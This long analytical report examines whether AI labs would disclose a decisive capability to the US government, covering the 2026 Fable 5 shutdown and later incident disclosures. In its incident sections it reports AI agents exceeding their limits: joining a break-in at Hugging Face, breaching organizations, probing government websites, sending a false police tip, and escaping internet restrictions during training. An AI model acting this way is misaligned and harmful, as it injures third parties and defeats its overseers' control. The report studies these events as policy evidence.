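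On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his researchers had obtained information about cyberattacks from Fable 5 that the model was supposed to withhold. It is unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to test the model (Nolan 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). At about 1 p.m. the next day, the White House called Anthropic and demanded that it disable its newest models within about 90 minutes (eWeek, *Anthropic vs Washington*).

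In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, including the company's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

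The two sides disagree about the hours before the letter. Sacks said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). A person familiar with Anthropic said the company had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Amodei reportedly argued in several calls that the jailbreak method was narrow. Anthropic later said the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

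Both accounts are consistent with the fact that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and Anthropic did so only after it received a legal order.

That same month, Amodei had asked for governments to have the power to block unsafe models. Anthropic repeated the request in its statement, but said that such a power needed a fair and transparent process set out in law, which this order lacked. The position is consistent, since a company can support a legal veto without obeying every order officials give. Anthropic's response also suggests that a lab which trusts its own tests may reject an informal warning from officials. Such a lab would probably also rely on its own tests when deciding whether to warn officials about a decisive capability.

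### The terms for switching the models back on

Senior Anthropic staff flew to Washington, and co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. On 26 June, the government let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

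In return, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could restore the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In his earlier letter, he had reserved a "right to reevaluate and adjust" the controls (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*).

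Anthropic has a federal reporting commitment that other labs may not have, although it comes from a settlement, not a statute. The reported terms cover misuse and security. They do not clearly require Anthropic to report a new capability that nobody has misused, but the protocols for future models could require that.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage labs from being open with the government about their models. His concern has some basis, since joint testing before the launch did not protect Anthropic from a sudden shutdown afterwards. But the order followed a warning from Amazon, and nothing suggests that Anthropic's own disclosures caused it. A lab that told officials nothing could still face a similar order if a partner or rival alerted them.

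The shutdown also alarmed foreign customers. A British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5, and some European lawmakers called the American power to shut it off a "kill switch". Other governments may trust a lab less if it brings in its own government, which matters to a company that sells worldwide.

### OpenAI's two cautious releases

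OpenAI changed its release plans at the US administration's request while Fable 5 was offline. On 26 June, it said it would first show GPT-5.6 to selected partners that the government had approved, and offer it more widely in the following weeks. Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

OpenAI accepted a request where Anthropic had waited for an order, but it did so under pressure. It had had two weeks to see what happened to a lab that refused, and an administration official had told reporters that any future model above the Mythos level would have to go through the government before release. Delaying a launch is also easier than recalling a product, so the comparison with Anthropic makes OpenAI look a little more cooperative than it was.

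OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra, its next major model, more publicly. On 7 August, Reuters reported that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical cyber capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it classified the model as Critical, and two days later it began giving selected organizations access, with paying customers to follow. The general version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the full cyber capabilities.

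Before OpenAI released Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute had access to a version with its cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported on 28 September that, in simulations, this version attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 per cent of runs. By then, the model had been on sale for several weeks. The known facts do not show that the institute could have stopped the release.

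OpenAI's warning in August informed the public and every government at once, including hostile ones. It gave officials a reason to prepare but did not give them the model. It is unclear when US officials first learned about Astra's abilities, or whether that was before 7 August.

At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The decision was cautious and costly, but it also removed a natural occasion for officials to examine the model, because the June order ties their access to a planned release.

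### Which models went through the June order

There is no public list of the models labs have submitted under the June order. Officials dealt with Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June, before the voluntary framework existed, so none of those cases was a submission under it.

Astra is the first model that a lab could plausibly have submitted under the August framework, though no submission has been proven. OpenAI was reportedly at the meeting where companies agreed to the framework, and it first released Astra 27 days after its public warning. That interval is close to the order's 30-day maximum, but the safety work alone could explain it.

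According to Mondaq, a lab that wants to submit a model also has to settle first what material it will share, who will receive it, and whether the government can protect model weights and trade secrets well enough. These questions would matter most for a lab's most valuable model. Because the process is secret, a lab gets no public credit for taking part and faces no obvious penalty for staying out.

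### Unprompted reports on automated research

The labs have been more open about automated AI research than the law requires. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude had produced more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September, it reported, using a broader measure, that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from below 1 per cent in February.

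OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern, its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours.

These reports are the closest labs have come to giving advance notice of a decisive capability. An official who saw Anthropic's figure rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months would have good reason to ask what the next one might be.

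The main weakness of these figures is that the companies choose what to measure and when to publish. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. A company-wide share also doesn't show how good the best internal model is, or how far it leads a rival's. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish, too, because it was preparing to sell shares and rapid progress attracts investors. But once a lab has published such a figure, it is harder to stop. If Anthropic did, officials and journalists would probably want to know why.

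### How long the labs took to report incidents

Reporting an incident is a different test of whether a lab will voluntarily involve the government, because the lab has to admit a failure. Several incidents involved government systems. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents were involved in an incident at a portal for Medicare, part of the US public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. Later that month, the Associated Press reported the company's disclosure that its agents had probed US government websites.

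Most of that delay came before OpenAI knew about the incident. The rest was between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August it found out. If the 15-day deadline in Anthropic's proposed law had applied, counting from the day OpenAI found out, the company would have met it only if that day was 26 August or later.

The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack during a test of their cyber skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

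Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. It disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. The false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and the contacts with government websites followed in October. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, as MeriTalk (2026) reports, citing The New York Times.

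| Incident | When it happened | When the lab knew | When the government knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | Late September, as part of a wider disclosure about government websites |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | OpenAI reported it to EU authorities, date unclear | 16 July, from Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August |
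| Claude models breach three organizations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
| Claude agents submit visa applications | May to August | Unclear | Unclear | October |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | October |
| An OpenAI agent gets past limits on internet access during training | 20 September | By 25 September | Unclear | By 25 September |

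The September incident at OpenAI came to light much faster than the Medicare one. OpenAI stopped the training run and made the event public within five days. The labs may have learned to report sooner, or this incident may have been easier to detect.

The delays before discovery are more worrying when it comes to a decisive capability. OpenAI took weeks to notice what its agents had done to a government system, even though the agents had acted outside the company. A lab could also be slow to recognise what a new internal model can do, and it could not report the capability until it did.

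For Anthropic's incidents, the missing dates make it impossible to say how much of the delay was ignorance and how much was choice.

### Notification becomes "not optional"

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is a vice chair.

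*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that, after Anthropic's October disclosures, the Force told AI companies that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". The Force also insisted that reporting is "not optional", which VandeHei and Allen call a striking assertion of federal authority, since Trump had approved a voluntary system only weeks earlier.

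The statement went further than the existing rules. At its first official meeting on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter and agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models, but it discussed no new laws or regulations. Two days later, Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting, which implies that no general duty to report existed yet. The Force has 120 days to make its recommendations, or until about 12 February 2027 if the period began with the meeting.

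The enforcement that followed in October was mild. Clayton said officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organizations, fix their systems and prevent a repetition. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, as Reuters had reported on 30 September, so the statement did not prompt that inquiry. A lab deciding whether to report an incident in late 2026 therefore faced the threat of official anger more than a defined penalty, but after the Fable 5 order that threat was still serious.

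Michael is to build the system through which labs will warn early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and similar problems. In March he called Anthropic a hostile party, so it may well volunteer little beyond what it must report.

The planned system also seems to be about things that go wrong. Clayton has described a broader aim, a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue that keeps the government informed of each step developers take. If the Force required this, developers might have to tell the government about a powerful model even if it had caused no harm.

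### What carries over to a decisive capability

Anthropic could not have used Mythos Preview in secret for its main purpose, which was finding software flaws so that they could be repaired. The software belonged to other companies and to volunteers, who had to know about the flaws before they could repair them. Anthropic also intended to charge for the model, so it had to tell customers what the model could do. A lab that automates AI research has no such need to tell anyone.

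Labs also had less to gain from staying silent in 2026 because their rivals were close behind. Clark said that Mythos was ahead of the curve but was not a "special model" (Fortune (2026)). Five months after Mythos launched, OpenAI had a model that it rated Critical, and in October Anthropic expanded a programme through which security professionals could apply for its advanced cyber tools. A lab that expects competitors to catch up within months gives away little by warning the government, whereas a lab with a decisive capability would be revealing an advantage that it might otherwise keep for good.

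Labs are under pressure to report incidents because the victim may disclose them first. Hugging Face did so before OpenAI had identified its own agents, and the State Department could in principle find strange visa applications in its records. A lab that hides an incident risks lawsuits and a worse scandal later, so reporting can be safer even for a selfish company. Successful research inside a lab doesn't create this pressure, because it injures no one who might complain.

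Labs also learned how the government may react. In April and May, officials had early information but were slow to use it, while in June they gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to withdraw a product. A lab with a decisive capability might fear that the government would take months to understand the model and then act within hours. That could persuade the lab to wait before involving officials, or to agree on a procedure with them in advance, as Anthropic began to do after the Fable 5 order.

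The reports on automated research are probably the best evidence that a lab would disclose its progress voluntarily. Customers did not need those figures, and no victim would have made them public if the labs had kept them secret. But Anthropic and OpenAI were competing closely when they published them, and evidence of rapid progress helped them attract investors and staff. A lab that was far ahead would have less need to impress either group, and so less reason to publish.

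## What founders and staff say about power and about the state

If a lab gained a decisive lead, a handful of founders and executives would choose whether to publish its progress, tell officials privately or say nothing. In 2017, when OpenAI had about 55 employees, its founders, some of whom would now face that choice, quarrelled over who would control an AGI if they built one. Musk's later lawsuit against the company made many of their emails public.

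The emails deserve more weight than recent interviews because the founders wrote them before they were trying to win a court case. But OpenAI published many of them to defend itself, and some passages are still redacted.

### The OpenAI founders' emails

In May 2015, Altman asked Musk whether the start-up investor Y Combinator, which Altman then ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He thought nobody could stop AI development and wanted someone other than Google to get there first. Unlike the original Manhattan Project, this one would be private. A foundation would own the technology. When the right use of it wasn't obvious, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Altman promised to support all regulation "aggressively". By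 November, he planned to require OpenAI's own board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

The founders also expected to become more secretive. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI. He thought everyone should benefit from the finished technology, but that OpenAI did not have to share the science. Musk answered "Yup". They were discussing publication, not briefings to officials, but a government that relied on OpenAI's published research could no longer have followed the work just as it became important.

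In July 2017, Musk sent his colleagues an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. Greg Brockman agreed and set out three stages for OpenAI: a non-profit until the end of the year, a for-profit company for research and hardware in 2018, and then a "Government project (when: ??)". OpenAI (2024) reproduces the email, but the company's summary of it mentions only the for-profit stage.

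Brockman's third stage is the clearest written evidence that a founder once expected his lab's work to end up with the state. He didn't name an agency or a capability that would trigger the transfer. He was answering a warning about China, so he may have wanted the state's protection more than its oversight. In January 2018, he wrote a three-year plan that gave the government a smaller role. OpenAI would offer officials "trusted, unbiased policy advice", partly to keep what he called the moral high ground.

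In August 2017, while the founders were negotiating over the for-profit company, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, Shivon Zilis, reported that Brockman and Sutskever insisted, as a condition, that no single person could have absolute control of AGI. Musk found this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company.

Musk made a more detailed offer on 13 September. He would "unequivocally have initial control", but this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 members, or perhaps 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". On a board of 16, he would appoint four members and the other founders would hold three seats. He wanted directors who understood technology and had strong morals. He did not suggest that any of them should represent a government.

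A week later, Sutskever and Brockman wrote in an email that the structure would let Musk end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want such control, but they thought he might keep it once the company made real progress. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared this fear and argued that, for the same reason, they should not build a company in which Musk could become a dictator. They also questioned Altman's motives, asking how AGI connected to his political goals. Musk called the email the final straw and said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to stay.

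The founders added to this story much later. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI recalled that Musk had talked about his children controlling AGI, but it did not cite a document from the time. Altman repeated the story under oath in May 2026. He also testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Musk's email of 13 September supports the claim that he wanted control only early on.

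Musk presented himself at the trial as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late (Semafor's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Jurors therefore did not weigh the merits (Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*), so the verdict does not settle whose account of 2017 is right.

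In court, Altman said the founders had not wanted AGI under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). A lab leader who believes this has a reason to refuse to hand AGI over to a single president. But the principle applies equally to chief executives, and in 2017 the founders tried to solve the problem mostly through the design of their own board.

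### Altman's approach to US intelligence in 2017

In the same summer, Altman himself went to US intelligence officials, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. He warned them of a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public funding so that OpenAI would not fall behind. When the officials asked for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at several meetings and once promised to send evidence but never did, according to the passage thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*.

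Landymore reports in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan* that an official who looked into Altman's claim about China's efforts concluded that he was using it as a "sales pitch". Altman told the magazine that he did not recall describing China's efforts in exactly this way.

The accounts of these conversations come from people's memories, but the sum of money they mention is consistent with the founders' emails. On 12 July 2017, Sutskever estimated that building AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. This was far more than OpenAI could easily raise from donors. Brockman wrote his three-stage list nine days after Sutskever's estimate.

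In this episode, a lab approached the government without any law or threat forcing it to. But Altman reportedly asked for funding, and nothing in the published account suggests that he offered to let officials test OpenAI's systems or have a say in its decisions. He told them about a rival's supposed progress rather than OpenAI's.

A lab with a decisive capability might tell officials much the same thing, that AI is about to change the balance of power, that China may be close behind, and that the lab needs help. Officials who have already heard this from a company raising money could reasonably doubt it. The lab would probably have to let them test the model before they believed it, so telling the government might achieve little without the second level of involvement.

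### The "countries plan"

OpenAI's executives also discussed raising money from several governments at once. Page Hedley, who advised the company on policy and ethics, had presented ways to avoid an international arms race over AI. Brockman reportedly proposed that OpenAI instead play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war. Staff called this the "countries plan".

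Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, compared the plan to a prisoner's dilemma. Each country might prefer that nobody paid OpenAI, but a country that refused could fall dangerously behind those that paid and received the technology, so all would feel pressure to pay. According to Hedley, the executives did not dispute the premise that OpenAI might sell an extremely destructive technology to Putin.

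OpenAI called this description "ridiculous" and said nobody had taken such a plan seriously. The company said that, at most, people had discussed frameworks to encourage cooperation between nations (PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*). Brockman also said he had not been serious. *The New Yorker*, citing documents from the time and several people involved, reported that executives grew more excited about the idea and discussed it with at least one potential donor. Clark now works for a competitor, so his account calls for some caution, but the documents make it harder to dismiss.

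The reported plan shows that a lab may approach governments as customers. If it sold a decisive capability to the highest bidder among them, it would be involving a state, though possibly not its own.

| Claim about 2017 | Written evidence from the time | Later accounts | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk sought control of the company that might build AGI | Emails from Musk and from his co-founders | Altman's testimony in 2026 | Musk says he was defending the original mission |
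| Musk spoke of passing control to his children | OpenAI's 2026 post cites none | OpenAI's post and Altman's testimony | Musk disputes OpenAI's wider account of the split |
| Brockman expected a government project | His email of 21 July | None needed | OpenAI's summary of the email leaves this stage out |
| Altman told officials of a Chinese AGI project | None quoted in the published extracts | People who spoke to *The New Yorker* | Altman does not recall putting it exactly that way |
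| Executives pursued the "countries plan" | Documents that *The New Yorker* says it reviewed | Hedley, Clark and other former staff | OpenAI says nobody took such a plan seriously |

### What leaders say should happen near AGI

Hassabis has described the most detailed plan for the final stage. In a DeepMind podcast in 2022, he imagined that developers might stop trying to improve performance as they approached a "grey zone" near AGI, so that scientists could study the systems closely. In 2025, he proposed an international research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. A separate body would watch for unsafe projects, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, and an organization like the United Nations would oversee both. At Davos in January 2026, he said he would support a pause if every other company and country also paused.

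The plan would share the work among many countries rather than hand it to Washington. It depends on institutions that do not yet exist, so it gives DeepMind little guidance if a decisive capability arrives before those institutions do. Hassabis could not carry it out alone either, because DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

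After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever helped found Safe Superintelligence in 2024, a company that planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Outsiders would have almost no products from which to judge such a company's progress. By November 2025, he had become more sympathetic to gradual release, because he thought people would understand powerful AI only once they had seen it. He also expected governments and the public to demand action as the systems became visibly stronger. A lab that releases its work in stages gives officials earlier warning.

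Musk has supported a pause while building a competitor. In March 2023, he signed an open letter that called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and asked governments to impose a moratorium if labs did not stop. OpenAI says he started xAI that same month. He did not pause on his own, though he may have believed that a universal pause would be best and that without one he should compete.

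Mark Zuckerberg's public vision gives the state a smaller role. In a July 2025 letter, he described a "personal superintelligence" that Meta would give to individuals, and contrasted it with systems that a central authority would direct. He acknowledged new safety concerns and said Meta would have to be careful about which models it published, which would leave that decision with Meta.

Altman's position has shifted. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*, reports that he wrote a newspaper article that year calling control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and setting out steps for companies and government to ensure that "democratic AI" defeated an authoritarian version. In March 2026 he said that a government project might be better, which recalls Brockman's 2017 list, but OpenAI has not turned either into a plan.

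Investors may also have a say. Amodei was still at OpenAI in 2019, when it negotiated its first large investment from Microsoft. He gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top demand concerned the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful project that was ahead and to help it instead. According to *The New Yorker*, as quoted by thezvi, Altman accepted the demand, but as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. He reportedly had to read the provision aloud after Altman denied that it existed. Altman said he did not remember this.

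OpenAI has since changed its structure and its agreements with Microsoft, so the provision may no longer apply. But it shows that founders can sincerely promise to join another project, including one run by a government, and then give an investor the power to stop them.

### Why lab leaders distrust the government

Amodei complains most openly that governments are too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. In an earlier essay from January 2026, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called it "deeply unclear" whether society's political systems were mature enough to wield the power of AI. Eric Schmidt was blunter about government's competence in 2023, saying that nobody in government could get AI rules right but that the industry could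 get them roughly right.

The slow official response to Mythos gives this complaint some support, but slowness is a better argument against giving the government daily control of research than against informing it. If officials need months to understand a new capability, a lab has a reason to tell them sooner. Labs have also been slow to understand their own systems, as when OpenAI took weeks to discover what its agents had done at the Medicare portal.

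A more serious complaint is that officials would understand the technology and abuse it. In the January essay, Amodei wrote that democracies needed powerful AI to defend themselves but could also turn it against their own people. An autocrat today needs soldiers, police and clerks to carry out orders, and can be thwarted if enough of them refuse. With an army of autonomous drones and AI systems that read everyone's messages, a few people might rule without their cooperation. This worry lay behind Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 also listed governments' use of AI to undermine democracy among the extreme risks to watch for.

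A leader with this fear might inform officials and even let them test a model, but refuse to give them the weights. The fear also depends on who holds office, so a lab might trust one administration and hide a breakthrough from the next.

The third complaint is that secrets would leak. Lab leaders rarely say this about officials in public. They raise it mainly in negotiations over access, where labs want assurances about model weights and trade secrets. They have some reason to worry, because military control did not keep the atomic bomb secret. Soviet spies infiltrated Los Alamos during the Manhattan Project (Fortune, 2024).

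But the labs' own security is open to the same criticism. In the *Fortune* article, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that American AI labs are full of security holes that China could exploit. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that all the frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to them. Outsiders cannot verify this broad claim, and the paper favours deeper government involvement. In 2024, Zuckerberg defended publishing Meta's models by arguing that keeping models closed would not stop foreign states from getting them, because a stolen model fits on a small drive and most technology companies could not prevent the theft. If a lab is already leaking, China might learn of a decisive capability that the lab had hidden from the US government.

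Critics also question the labs' legitimacy, since nobody elected their leaders. Amodei partly agrees. In the January essay, he named AI companies as a source of risk because they control data centres, train the strongest models and influence millions of users. He proposed closer public scrutiny of the companies, along with limits on governments.

Company boards have not always been a strong check. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. *The New Yorker* reported that Altman had privately promised, years earlier, to resign as chief executive if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to. All three confirmed this, and Brockman described the promise as informal and altruistic. The board was alarmed when it found out, because Altman had in effect chosen his own overseers.

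According to a *New Yorker* article quoted by thezvi, Altman did not mention in many hours of briefings with OpenAI's board that Microsoft had put an early ChatGPT into use in India before finishing a mandatory safety check. A director learned of it when an employee approached her after a meeting. If the account is right, even the people whose job was to supervise the company were not briefed on a risky release, and a government would have had even less chance of hearing about it.

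### How staff could push a lab either way

The "countries plan" ended after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley thought Altman always gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk that the plan would cause a war between great powers. That interpretation is consistent with the labour market of 2017, when OpenAI was small and Google could offer its researchers far more money.

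Staff have most often used this power against military work. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. But in late April 2026, the Pentagon reached an agreement to use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose", according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026).

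During Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders to uphold Anthropic's two limits, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March over its Pentagon agreement. Staff who hold these views would probably resist handing a decisive capability to the military. They might still want a civilian agency to test it, so their protests are not evidence that they would oppose all government involvement.

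Other employees have wanted more outside scrutiny than their employers offered. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that companies knew far more about the dangers than governments did and had only weak duties to share what they knew. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization. OpenAI agreed that debate was important and replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, but an internal hotline does not give employees a way to reach regulators.

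Contracts can discourage such warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had left OpenAI that spring. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not enforce such agreements. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's contracts could also stop staff from warning federal authorities without the company's consent. OpenAI said its policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures.

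Leopold Aschenbrenner said he had sent OpenAI's directors a memo warning that the company was poorly protected against foreign spies, and that the memo contributed to his dismissal in 2024. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure. He later published a forecast that the state would take over AGI development. The forecast is much less useful to officials than a current employee's account of an unreleased model.

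An employee who wanted to inform the government about a decisive capability could contact CAISI, a member of Congress or an intelligence agency without the lab's permission. The employee would need convincing evidence and an official able to understand it. Legal protection would be uncertain if the lab had broken no rule. The employee might also fear the government as much as the lab's executives do, and keep quiet for the same reasons.

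Leaders can also reassure worried staff with promises. OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of its computing power to the team for controlling superintelligent AI, and Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, called the promise a "pretty effective retention tool". Four people who worked on or closely with the team told *The New Yorker* that it received between 1 and 2 per cent. Some researchers believed that OpenAI kept its better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes. A promise to involve the government later could calm staff in the same way, because they would not find out until then whether their leaders meant it.

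Automated research would weaken the staff's position further. A lab could limit knowledge of its best model to a small team, so fewer people could warn anyone. If AI systems did most of the work, resignations would also hurt the company less than they did in 2017. Staff therefore have the most influence before a lab reaches decisive capability, when they can still make their leaders agree to a procedure for telling the government.

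## What the incentives predict

Whatever a lab's founders and staff believe, its leaders also have to think about revenue, competitors, lawsuits and foreign spies. These pressures affect both sincere and cynical chief executives, so they help predict what a lab might do when outsiders can't tell what its leaders want.

### What a lab could lose by telling

A lab that told the government about a powerful model would first put its revenue at risk, because officials might ask it to delay the model while it still had bills to pay. Anthropic described a related problem in its S-1, the prospectus a US company files before selling shares to the public. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. If revenue grows too slowly, the company could run short of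 cash and default on financing agreements.

Anthropic's fixed costs are large. It had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and from December it expected to pay SpaceX alone about $3.1 billion a month for computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and the money it had on hand at $131 billion. Anthropic could therefore probably survive a delay of a few months, especially if customers kept paying for its older models.

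A long delay could drive those customers away. In July, Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) reported that US companies were increasingly turning to cheaper Chinese models just as the administration was blocking access to some of the best American ones. Anthropic told investors that the government could again impose restrictions like those on Fable 5, and that such measures could damage the company's reputation whatever the outcome, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

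Rivals could also catch up. If a lab is six months ahead and stops for three months while its competitors continue, it loses half its lead. It loses even more if its AI systems were improving their successors, because each improvement would have sped up the next. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, this kind of self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company claims it would lose to its rivals without it. If a lab in that position told officials about this work, they could stop the work it most needs to continue.

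Telling the government also lets more people in on the secret. Rivals could benefit from a leak even without the model weights, because once they knew that a method worked, they would know where to spend their research money. Some of the companies that officials might ask for help are rivals themselves. For example, Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing power, and all three have their own AI models.

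### The fear of nationalization

A lab's leaders could also lose control of the company. In June, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, went further than his March warning and predicted full nationalization within two years, according to The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026). He said he had been privately warning leading AI executives for six months, and that Senator Bernie Sanders' plan for 50 per cent public ownership would soon look moderate.

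David Sacks opposed nationalization because he feared what the state would do with AI. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that he argued government ownership would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. He said officials could then use AI to watch Americans, enforce political conformity and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Sacks blamed AI executives for the public's mood, saying they had publicized the technology's dangers without explaining its benefits.

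Neither Karp nor Sacks is a neutral forecaster. Palantir's main AI product depends on the labs' models, and the company would have had to rebuild parts of it if it had lost access to Claude because of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic (Gioino, 2026, *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*). Karp therefore gains if labs cooperate with the military. Sacks had just helped stop an order that would have created a voluntary review of models, so he also opposed far milder forms of state involvement.

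Their fear still has some basis. Cato Institute (2026) counts more than 20 companies in which the administration has taken equity stakes since 2025. But a minority stake falls well short of control, and The Next Web pointed out that nobody had yet introduced the legislation that public ownership of the labs would require. Kalash thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies and expects the state to gain influence gradually, through shares, subsidies, public contracts and control over computing power.

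*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) argues that AI labs may be more vulnerable to government takeover than defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin. These contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across politically important districts. An AGI company could try the same, but it would employ few people relative to its value, and voters might blame it for destroying jobs elsewhere. It might also earn huge profits and become central to national security, which would make it a tempting target. A lab that tells officials its capability is decisive therefore gives them a reason to take it over.

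The Hindustan Times column *AI wars* calls superintelligence a potentially "lose-lose" bet for investors, because the labs lose vast sums if they are wrong about it, and Washington may insist on monopolizing what they have built if they are right.

Fear of a government takeover can also make a lab more willing to talk to officials. If the lab expects a takeover no matter what it does, it might prefer to negotiate early, while officials still need its help and before an election or a scandal hardens their position.

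### What a lab could gain by telling

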